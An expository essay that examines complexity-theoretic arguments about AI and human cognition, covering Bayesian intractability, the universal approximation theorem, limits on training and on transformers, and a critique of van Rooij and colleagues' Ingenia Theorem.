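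Bayesian models of thought are a prominent target of this criticism. They describe people as assigning probabilities to possible explanations and updating them as evidence arrives. Suppose a stranger on the pavement raises an arm. The stranger could be hailing a taxi, greeting a friend or both. In these models, an observer weighs how likely each goal was beforehand and how likely the gesture would be given that goal. With 60 possible goals that can occur in any combination, the observer would have about 10¹⁸ combinations to compare.

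Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general. Defenders of the models usually answered that the brain only approximates the calculation, perhaps by imagining possible situations at random and seeing which fit the evidence. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij replied in 2011, in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, that approximation does not solve the problem. They cited proofs that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard, including one by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby from 1993.

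An invented example shows why. Suppose someone sets the 60 variables of a 3SAT problem by tossing 60 coins, then tosses another coin, X. A bell rings if X lands heads and the 60 values satisfy every clause. It also rings if X lands tails and 70 more coins all land heads. If the bell rings, how likely is it that X landed heads?

If no assignment satisfies the clauses, the probability is zero. If at least one does, the probability is more than 99.9%, because the bell is then at least 1,024 times as likely to ring with X heads as with X tails. An estimate accurate to within 49 percentage points would therefore reveal whether a solution exists, so a fast method for making such estimates would solve 3SAT. Sampling fails because the bell almost never rings. If only one assignment works, a program simulating the coins would need more than 10¹⁸ attempts, on average, for the bell to ring once.

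Kwisthout and colleagues argued that describing a process as an approximation does not show that it is both fast and accurate, which seems right. They did not claim that the brain never samples. Their argument leaves defenders of Bayesian models with two main replies.

Some researchers accept that the brain's approximations are often poor. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in 2016 that people draw only a few samples, and that this explains several well-known errors in human judgement. The hardness proofs do not apply to such a theory, because it does not require the approximations to be accurate in every case. But it has to explain why people's judgements are so often good.

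Others restrict the problem, as Kwisthout and colleagues themselves recommended. Mark Blokpoel and colleagues (2013) analysed a Bayesian model of how people infer each other's goals and looked for conditions that make it tractable, such as having few goals to consider. This approach has the advantage of being testable, since people should become slow or inaccurate when the conditions do not hold. Everyday evidence is also rarely as improbable as the bell, which may be why sampling works as well as it does.

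Even a guaranteed ratio may be the wrong kind of approximation for a theory of thought. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed in 1998 that people decide what to believe by dividing claims into accepted and rejected ones as coherently as possible. If the only relations between claims are conflicts between pairs, this is the Max-Cut problem, and they pointed out that Goemans and Williamson's method guarantees at least 0.878 of the greatest possible coherence. The philosopher Elijah Millgram objected in 2000 that a set of beliefs can be almost as coherent as the best one but have very different contents. For example, a detective's two best theories of a murder might score 100 and 97 for coherence but have different culprits.

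The same difficulty affects Bayesian models. Kwisthout proved in 2013 that it is NP-hard to determine even a single detail of the most probable explanation. A good score might be enough for a human-level machine, but a machine meant to be human-like would have to reach conclusions similar to a person's, which a good score does not ensure.

### The same limits for brains and machines

The tractable cognition thesis implies that computers can do in a reasonable time whatever people can, although these results are sometimes used to suggest the opposite. If a brain is not a quantum computer and performs a task in polynomial time, then by the extended Church-Turing thesis an ordinary computer can too. If an ability seems both NP-hard and easy for people, the NP-hard problem is most likely a poor description of what people do.

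In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson writes that P ≠ NP would be a limit on digital computers that "might plausibly apply to human brains just as well". It would be surprising if it did not, because nobody has found a person who can reliably solve large, arbitrary 3SAT problems, and there is no reason to expect natural selection or experience to produce this ability.

NP-hardness therefore does little to support the premise that some human ability is beyond computers. A polynomial-time program could still be too slow on existing hardware or, as van Rooij and colleagues argue, too hard to find by learning from human data.

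## The universal approximation theorem and what training can reach

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and the universal approximation theorem states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. According to Landgrebe and Smith, their opponents argue from this theorem that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. But such a network can exist without anyone having a way to find it.

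### What the theorem states

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the simplest kind of network, k units all receive the same list of numbers x, and the output is a weighted sum of their results:

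g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_kσ(w_k·x + b_k)

Suppose that f is a continuous function (its graph has no jumps) on a region that is bounded (it does not extend to infinity) and closed (it includes its edges). If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any margin above zero, some number of units and some choice of weights make g(x) differ from f(x) by less than that margin everywhere in the region.

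George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for S-shaped activation functions, which rise from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a more general version the same year. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that any continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, g is a polynomial of degree at most 3 however many units it has, so it cannot follow a graph with many bends.

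### A network that approximates x²

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one input and ReLU units. Joining closely spaced points on a continuous graph with straight lines approximates the graph. The output of a ReLU unit can be zero up to a chosen point and then rise in a straight line, so adding a unit bends the network's graph at that point. With enough units, a network can produce any series of joined straight lines.

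To approximate x² between 0 and 1, we can mark the points at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes of the five pieces are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8, so five units are enough:

g(x) = 0.2 ReLU(x) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.4) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.6) + 0.4 ReLU(x − 0.8)

The error is largest halfway between two marked points. At x = 0.5, for instance, the network gives 0.26 instead of 0.25, and the error is never more than 0.01. Doubling the number of units would cut the maximum error to a quarter.

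If f has several inputs, one can first approximate it by a sum of waves, each of which varies in only one direction. Each wave depends only on the number w·x, so ReLU units can approximate it just as they approximate x².

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. Beyond x = 1, the network for x² continues in a straight line with slope 1.8, so at x = 3 it gives 4.6 instead of 9. At x = −1 it gives 0 instead of 1. More units could cover a larger interval, but no finite number of ReLU units can stay close to x² for all x.

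### How large the network has to be

The theorem puts no limit on the number of units. A simple way to approximate a function of several inputs is to divide the input space into small cells and fit the function in each one. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and the cells have sides of 0.1, there are 100 cells for two inputs and 10¹⁰ for ten. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so the number of cells would have about three million digits.

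No network design can keep networks small for arbitrary functions of many inputs. Splitting the range of each of ten inputs into ten parts gives 10¹⁰ cells. If a function has a small bump in each cell, pointing either up or down, there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ such functions. Approximating each one with an error smaller than the bumps requires a different network, and most of these networks would need roughly ten billion bits or more to store their weights.

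Most functions that people care about are less arbitrary. They can often be built up in stages, and a network with several layers can exploit this. *Rosenblatt’s First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* compares networks that trace n tangled paths through L stages of a maze. The network with one hidden layer needs about (n!)ᴸ units, while the deep one needs about 2Ln². For five paths and three stages, that is about 1.7 million units compared with 150.

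*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) avoids the cells in a more general way, by starting from a circuit that computes the function and replacing each gate with a few units. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so one unit can act as an AND gate. The network's size then depends on the circuit's size, not on the number of cells. Any polynomial-time program corresponds to circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. So if human abilities are tractable, as the tractable cognition thesis holds, networks that reproduce them need not be astronomically large. This is a better reason for optimism about neural networks than the universal approximation theorem.

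### Whether it matters that thought is a function

In a weak sense, thought is a function whose input can be a person's whole history and whose output is the probabilities of the possible responses, as in the giant table that covers an entire life. Since that table is finite, a continuous function can match every row, and the theorem implies that some network approximates that function.

But a network that only stored the table would be as useless as the table. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function of one variable on a closed, bounded interval, if their degree can be as high as necessary, and this is not evidence that polynomials could ever think.

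The theorem answers the objection that networks are too simple to represent what people do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks cannot become generally intelligent at any size, partly because they are static function approximators. Bui also argues that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. But being static in this sense is not much of an obstacle, because a fixed function can still produce behaviour that adapts to events if its input includes what has happened so far.

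### What the theorem leaves out

To train a network, a computer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. The theorem does not imply that this will find good weights, or even that any procedure could.

The halting problem provides an extreme case. We can number all programs and define a graph whose height at 1/n is 1/n if program n halts and 0 if it does not. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines and setting the height at 0 to 0 makes the graph continuous, so for any N some network approximates it closely enough to show which of the first N programs halt. But no training procedure could produce such a network for every N, because that procedure would solve the halting problem.

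Training can also take too long. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden units and one output unit, all of which output only 0 or 1. The proof shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights would make such a network classify every training example correctly. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a result for ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs. Deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is also NP-hard.

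These results are about worst cases, and engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by using more units than necessary. With as many ReLU units as examples, fitting the examples is easy. One can reduce each input to a single number with a random weighted sum, sort the examples by that number and join them with straight lines, as with x². *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* describes simulations with a function that a very compact network can compute exactly. Training had great difficulty finding that network, but did better with even a few extra units, mainly in the first hidden layer.

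A function that fits the examples can still be wrong between them. Many functions equal x² at the six marked points but differ from it everywhere else. If all we know about a function is that it changes slowly, we need about one example for each cell, or ten billion for ten inputs. A method can learn from fewer examples only if its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the function.

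Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem requires a fixed, closed and bounded region, while natural systems have "open, shifting domains". A machine with a fixed set of sensors can satisfy the requirement, since each pixel of a camera, for example, has a maximum brightness. The practical problem is that the training examples may cover only a small part of the region. Someone who wanted a network to compute x² between 0 and 10, but had examples only from 0 to 1, could easily end up with one that gives 4.6 instead of 9 at x = 3.

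Functions with jumps are less of a problem. If the right answer is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others, a continuous network must be wrong by about a half somewhere near 0.5. But it can be right everywhere outside a band around 0.5, and larger weights make that band as narrow as one likes. These errors matter only if many inputs fall close to 0.5.

Finally, the theorem is about a fixed function. A network that has learned last year's slang may misunderstand this year's. Including the date in the input would make the function fixed again, but next year's dates would lie outside the range of the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith go further and doubt that human thought is a stable function at all.

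### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that, even in ordinary scientific computing, a suitable network can exist that training cannot find. They considered problems like reconstructing an image from a medical scan. The scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the data. A standard method represents each image by a set of numbers, most of them close to zero, and chooses the image that fits the measurements and whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values. The network has to compute this image from the measurements.

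For these problems, accurate networks always exist. They can also be stable, meaning that a tiny change in the measurements does not greatly change the image. But for any whole number K above 2 and any positive whole number L, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm can produce a network correct to K digits for every problem in the class. An algorithm that uses random numbers cannot do so with a probability above ½.
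- Some algorithm can produce networks correct to K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data.
- Some algorithm can produce networks correct to K − 2 digits from at most L training samples.

A small example shows how such a barrier can arise. Suppose we want two numbers x₁ and x₂ such that x₁ + (1 + d)x₂ = 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| is as small as possible. If d is slightly above zero, the best choice is x₁ = 0, with x₂ just under 1. If d is slightly below zero, it is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If d is exactly zero, these two solutions and every mixture of them are equally good. An algorithm can read any finite number of digits of d. When d is zero, it has to stop reading at some point and answer, and that answer will be far from correct for some other d that starts with the same zeros. Choosing at random gives at best an even chance of being close.

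The barrier also appears in experiments. In the lecture slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook reports training two kinds of network on 8,000 samples from a class built so that an error of 0.001 could not be reached. The errors were about 0.0026 and 0.003, and they stayed the same when the input data became a million times more precise.

The theorem applies to every network architecture. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, a preprint of the paper, points out that the theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. But the theorem concerns classes of problems constructed in the proof, and whether an algorithm is right on every problem in them. If K is 10, an algorithm can still get eight digits right from very little data. Colbrook and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds stable and accurate networks under conditions that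 medical scans typically meet. The error of these networks shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level that depends on the noise in the measurements and the type of image.

A University of Cambridge article about the research opens by stating that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations", which is a broader claim than the theorem establishes. The theorem also does not show that people can do anything computers cannot, because a person who could read only finitely many digits of d would face the same problem.

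Other papers prove similar limits on training. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed design produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) shows that no algorithm can always find the best weights for a certain small network, even approximately. But very different weights can compute nearly the same function, and the paper does not rule out approximating the function that the best weights compute.

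According to *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), a computer can reliably run a network once somebody has found it, so the difficulty lies in training. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) explores quantization, which restricts calculations to a fixed set of rounded numbers, as a practical solution. In the example above, a nonzero d could then no longer be arbitrarily close to zero.

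### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list by adding a weighted average of information from other tokens. A small network like those described above then processes the result. After the last layer, the transformer produces one new token, adds it to the text and starts again.

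A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is, so in one pass it can do many calculations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the implications in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, mostly assuming that the number of digits in the calculations grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Under that assumption, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

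TC⁰ circuits can multiply two long numbers. But most specialists believe they cannot track a ball hidden under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, because where each swap sends the ball depends on all the earlier swaps. By August 2026 nobody had proved this, or even ruled out that TC⁰ includes every problem solvable in polynomial time. A stronger limit has been proved for models that compute with a fixed number of digits. One pass of such a model cannot determine, for texts of every length, whether more than half of the letters are A's.

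### How written steps help

A transformer can get around these limits by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. In the cup problem, it can write where the ball is after each swap, so that each pass has to deal with only one swap. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how the number of steps affects what a transformer can do:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
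|---|---|
| In proportion to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. At each step, the transformer outputs the machine's state, the symbol the machine just wrote on the tape and the direction the head moved. To read the current square, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then uses attention to find the most recent earlier step at which the head was there. The symbol written at that step is still on the square.

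Language models that reason in writing can produce thousands of tokens before they answer, running one pass for each, so a proof that a single pass cannot solve a problem does not show that a language model cannot solve it.

### What it means to call a transformer Turing-complete

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything Turing machines can. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers are Turing-complete when they write out steps and use softmax attention, the kind used in practice. Earlier proofs relied on simplified forms of attention.

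Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most such proofs do not apply to any single language model. A real model has a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and calculates with a fixed number of digits. The proofs let one or both grow with the length of the task, so they describe a family of ever larger models. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) is more realistic because it keeps the number of weights and digits fixed, but it still requires the window to grow. It shows that the window serves as memory, since a longer window lets a transformer solve the problems that a Turing machine could solve with correspondingly more tape.

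A fixed model's abilities therefore depend on how it handles text that no longer fits. Many programs that run language models replace the older part of a conversation with a summary. Cui and colleagues show that if the summary is the only record, the system has a fixed amount of memory and cannot check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical. If the model instead reads from the front of a queue of text and adds its output to the back, its memory is proportional to the length of the input. A system that can read and change files can be Turing-complete.

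Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its steps. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but when the sums are long enough, rounding prevents the transformer from distinguishing one length from another. They also prove that an agent, which combines transformers with a memory and simple tools, can compute anything a Turing machine can.

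The limit on a single transformer also applies to other real computers. A laptop has finite memory, and people call it Turing-complete only because they could keep adding storage. Similarly, a person without paper could not add a pair of million-digit numbers, and a language model with access to files is like a person with plenty of paper.

Turing-completeness is also easy to achieve. Cui and colleagues note that even a poor model is part of a Turing-complete system if it can run Python programs. Like the universal approximation theorem, proofs of Turing-completeness show that suitable weights exist, but not whether a model can learn them from data.

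## Whether learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

Even if some neural network would behave as people do, training still has to find its weights. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that no method of learning from examples of human behaviour could find them in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, AI systems trained on human data can match human thought only in part.

### An engineer with perfect data

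The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations, and the examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Real engineers train their models mostly on text from the internet, often without knowing who wrote a passage or what prompted it.

Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Since van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, a suitable program exists. The method only has to succeed occasionally, and it succeeds if it produces a program that acts as a person might slightly more often than random choice would.

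Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even with these advantages, the real task must be infeasible too.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning, and represent situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s. The formal statement uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of bits that describe a situation |
| s | A situation |
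| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that people might show in situation s |
| D | The distribution that produces Ingenia's examples, each a situation paired with a behaviour |
| A | The program that Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is what it does in situation s |
| K | The greatest length the program may have |
| ε(n) | How far the program must beat chance |
| δ(n) | How likely the learning method must be to find such a program |

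Given K and a way to draw examples from D, the task is to find a program A, no longer than K, such that with probability at least δ(n)

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the share of all behaviours that are human-like in that situation, which is how often random choice would succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues assume this share is the same in every situation.

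Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, suppose n is 100 and people might show 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours in each situation. Choosing a behaviour at random would pick one of those 256 25% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n, the program has to do so 26% of the time, and if δ(n) is 1/n², the method has to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

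The result holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time. The difficulty is therefore in finding the program rather than running it, so the theorem is compatible with the tractable cognition thesis.

### Hirahara's hardness result

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a way to draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

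- Some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case holds. If n is 100 and c is 0.99, the extra term is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

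Distinguishing a perfect pattern from no usable pattern can be hard, because a perfectly regular pattern can look random to anyone who does not know the rule, and there are about 2ᵏ programs to try. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, which settled a long-standing question in the theory of learning.

### The Ingenia Theorem

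Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and they prove it by contradiction. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is ½. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times on new examples.
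3. Test each resulting program on further examples and keep the one with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats ½, and "chance" if it does not.

If a perfect program exists, each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding a program that beats chance by ε(n). With the numbers above, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. If no short program beats chance, no run can find one, but some programs will score above chance on the test by luck. With a million test examples for each program, the highest-scoring of 100,000 such programs would score about 50.2%, whereas a program that really beat chance by one percentage point would score about 51%.

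Each step takes polynomial time, so the whole procedure does too. Because Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, the procedure would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This method would use random numbers and have a small probability of error, so the claim of intractability depends on the slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP that also rules out such methods, though this is not a weak point of the argument.

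### The claim that present systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that no existing AI system meets even its low standard, because engineers built each system in a limited time and so cannot have solved an intractable problem. They also conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

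Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. If it were feasible to model each part of cognition and join the parts, it would be feasible to model the whole, which contradicts the theorem. They extend their conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations.

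In support, they cite an earlier result, which *Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) recounts. Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, argued in 2021 that even perfect and complete observations of people's behaviour would not make it straightforward to infer the mental processes behind it.

If the whole is intractable, the argument about parts is valid, but some of the other conclusions still would not follow. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", which sounds worse than it is. There are 2ⁿ possible situations of n bits, so a program that was right in 99% of them would also be wrong in exponentially many, or about 10²⁸ when n = 100.

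### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

The main problem is that the argument uses D for two different distributions. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which need not involve people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance. The four-step procedure would then not work, and there would be no contradiction.

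Guerzhoy points out that the appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' paper requires the learning method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with this requirement, but the problem is then to learn any pattern that an efficient program could produce, and "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for it. Computer scientists already believed that no feasible method can solve that problem.

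Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by content. The proof uses no facts about people, so we could read "situation" as "photograph" and "behaviour" as "label". The same reasoning would then show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012.

Guerzhoy's other example is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, but the proof would apply to it just as well. The example therefore avoids a possible objection to the ImageNet one, which is that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

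The theorem is thus a worst-case result. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, note that the standard theory of learning requires a learner to succeed on every function in a class and every distribution of examples. Such a learner is impossible if every method fails on at least one distribution. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues' inference to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem is NP-hard. The puzzle might have a structure that makes it easy, and human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess.

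Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that some program can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is far too weak to limit D to human behaviour, since a program can also quickly produce strings of symbols that no person would write.

### Where the hard cases come from

The distributions in Hirahara's proof are very unlike human behaviour. Hirahara constructs them with pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The generators serve as a "one-time encryption scheme" that hides the pattern from any program too small to contain certain random functions.

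Hirahara adds in lecture slides that the hidden perfect program computes a linear function. For strings of bits, this means it outputs whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. Such a rule is easy to learn if the answer can be long enough. Each example gives one equation about which positions matter, and ordinary algebra can solve the equations. A modest multiple of n examples is enough to find a rule that predicts well, and the rule takes about n bits to write down.

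In the hard cases, K must therefore be smaller than about n, so that the difficulty is finding a rule short enough to be allowed. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as Ingenia's memory for storing the program, and mention that Ingenia can buy more. In the cases on which their proof depends, buying enough memory to raise K slightly above n would solve the problem. Real AI systems are not short of memory in this way, since a large language model takes up far more memory than any text it can process at once.

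But allowing longer programs does not make every distribution learnable. Suppose x is a message and y is one bit of its encrypted form. A short program that contains the secret key predicts y perfectly, but anyone who learned to beat chance from examples would have found a weakness in the cipher. If secure encryption is possible, there are distributions that no feasible method can learn, however long its programs can be. The assumption that secure encryption is possible is stronger than the one van Rooij and colleagues use, but it is also widely accepted. Their general conclusion about learning is therefore probably right even without a limit on program length. But Guerzhoy observes that nobody has shown that such distributions arise naturally in human behaviour.

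### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about people would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and there isn't one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that human-like intelligence has no universal definition either.

The theorem's standard, beating chance, is too low to serve as a definition of human-like behaviour. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters or fewer. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so random choice almost never produces a reply a person might give. A program that always replied "Sorry, what do you mean?" would give a plausible human reply in a fair share of conversations, and so would easily beat chance. The claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's standard is therefore wrong, at least for typed conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher standard, but they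 would have to show that human behaviour is too hard to learn to that standard.

A repaired proof would also have to cover more than the behaviour of one fixed group of people. A problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody knows it. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists, so one fast method is to ignore the data and print that program. To rule this out, the proof would have to let D be any of a large family of distributions, such as the behaviour of all possible human societies, and show that no single method can learn them all.

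Another possible way to repair the argument is to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as an arbitrary program. People can follow algorithms, and a patient person could encrypt messages by hand. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They write down intermediate steps instead, and if the data include these steps, learning may become much easier.

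If the data leave the steps out, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For instance, a person might encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which is a list of random digits used only once. An AI cannot learn to predict the encrypted text without seeing the pad, but neither can other people. Guerzhoy adds that somebody has probably already written programs for the complicated algorithms people carry out, and that those programs could be in the training data. To repair the proof, someone would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

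### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

The remaining obstacle Guerzhoy raises is that a learning method might have an inductive bias that suits human behaviour. Any learning requires some inductive bias. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the answers for six of them. Four rules fit these answers, one for each way to fill in the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets half of the missing answers right on average across the four rules. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases, which for yes-or-no questions means no better than guessing.

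Learning works in practice because the patterns people care about are not a random selection from all possible rules. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, which means they apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture. A detector for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a black-and-white picture needs nine weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 picture needs a million. This design suits photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. The design would not help if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, even though the scrambled pictures would contain the same information.

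The Ingenia Theorem covers all learning methods, and so all inductive biases. But it shows only that each method fails on some distribution, not that every method fails on human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias good enough for AGI, and does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Whether it is learnable remains an open question, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one answer over the other.

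### The 2026 restatement

The journal that published van Rooij and colleagues' paper published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion without discussing the objections. They warn psychologists not to use AI systems as substitutes for human participants or as theories of the mind.

They write that the sun will die out sooner than anyone will create AGI through machine learning. Even a correct proof that the task is NP-hard would not support this, because NP-hardness concerns how the worst-case time grows with the size of the problem, and does not imply how long a problem of any particular size would take.

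Their wording became slightly more cautious before publication. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the published article, they replaced "possibly" with "realistically" and limited the claim to behaviour across many domains. In a footnote to the preprint, they acknowledged that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks".

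This is a sensible concession, but it fits poorly with the theorem. The proof does not depend on the situations coming from many domains, and the behaviours in Perfect-vs-Chance are single bits. If the proof showed that general human behaviour is unlearnable, it would also show that narrow tasks with inputs of unlimited length are unlearnable. Van Rooij and Guest need some other reason to think breadth makes the difference.

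### Evolution and children

Human minds exist, so some physical process produced them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who believes no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language must therefore accept either that P = NP or that evolution on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event. Guerzhoy argues that doubting P ≠ NP would be the more reasonable of the two. It seems even more reasonable to give up the original belief.

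The dilemma does not refute the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution never had to solve AI-by-Learning. It had no examples of human behaviour to copy, and whatever our ancestors came to do counted as human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and an entire planet, so its success does not show that the task can be done quickly. Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues argued in 2020 that theories which rely on evolution to make thought tractable only move the difficulty to evolution, which must then find the right design.

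But evolution is evidence against the wider claim that human-level cognition is intractable to create by any means. Engineers can also improve a system by rewarding success instead of copying people. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself, without training on any human games.

Children are a closer parallel to Dr. Ingenia. They observe what people do in various situations and learn to behave similarly, from imperfect data and far less of it than AI companies use. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens. If no feasible method could learn human behaviour from examples even slightly better than chance, children could not do it either.

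The natural reply, that children inherit brains already suited to human life, is very plausible. But it amounts to saying that children have a good inductive bias, and the theorem was supposed to hold for every method, whatever its bias. What children inherit is also limited in size, since the human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each and so can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Engineers could not find the right 750 megabytes by blind search, but they may not need to match the human design, and they can use what they know about learning and the brain.

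### Feasible and inevitable

Van Rooij and colleagues also wanted to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon. They are right that this claim does not follow from cognition being computation. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

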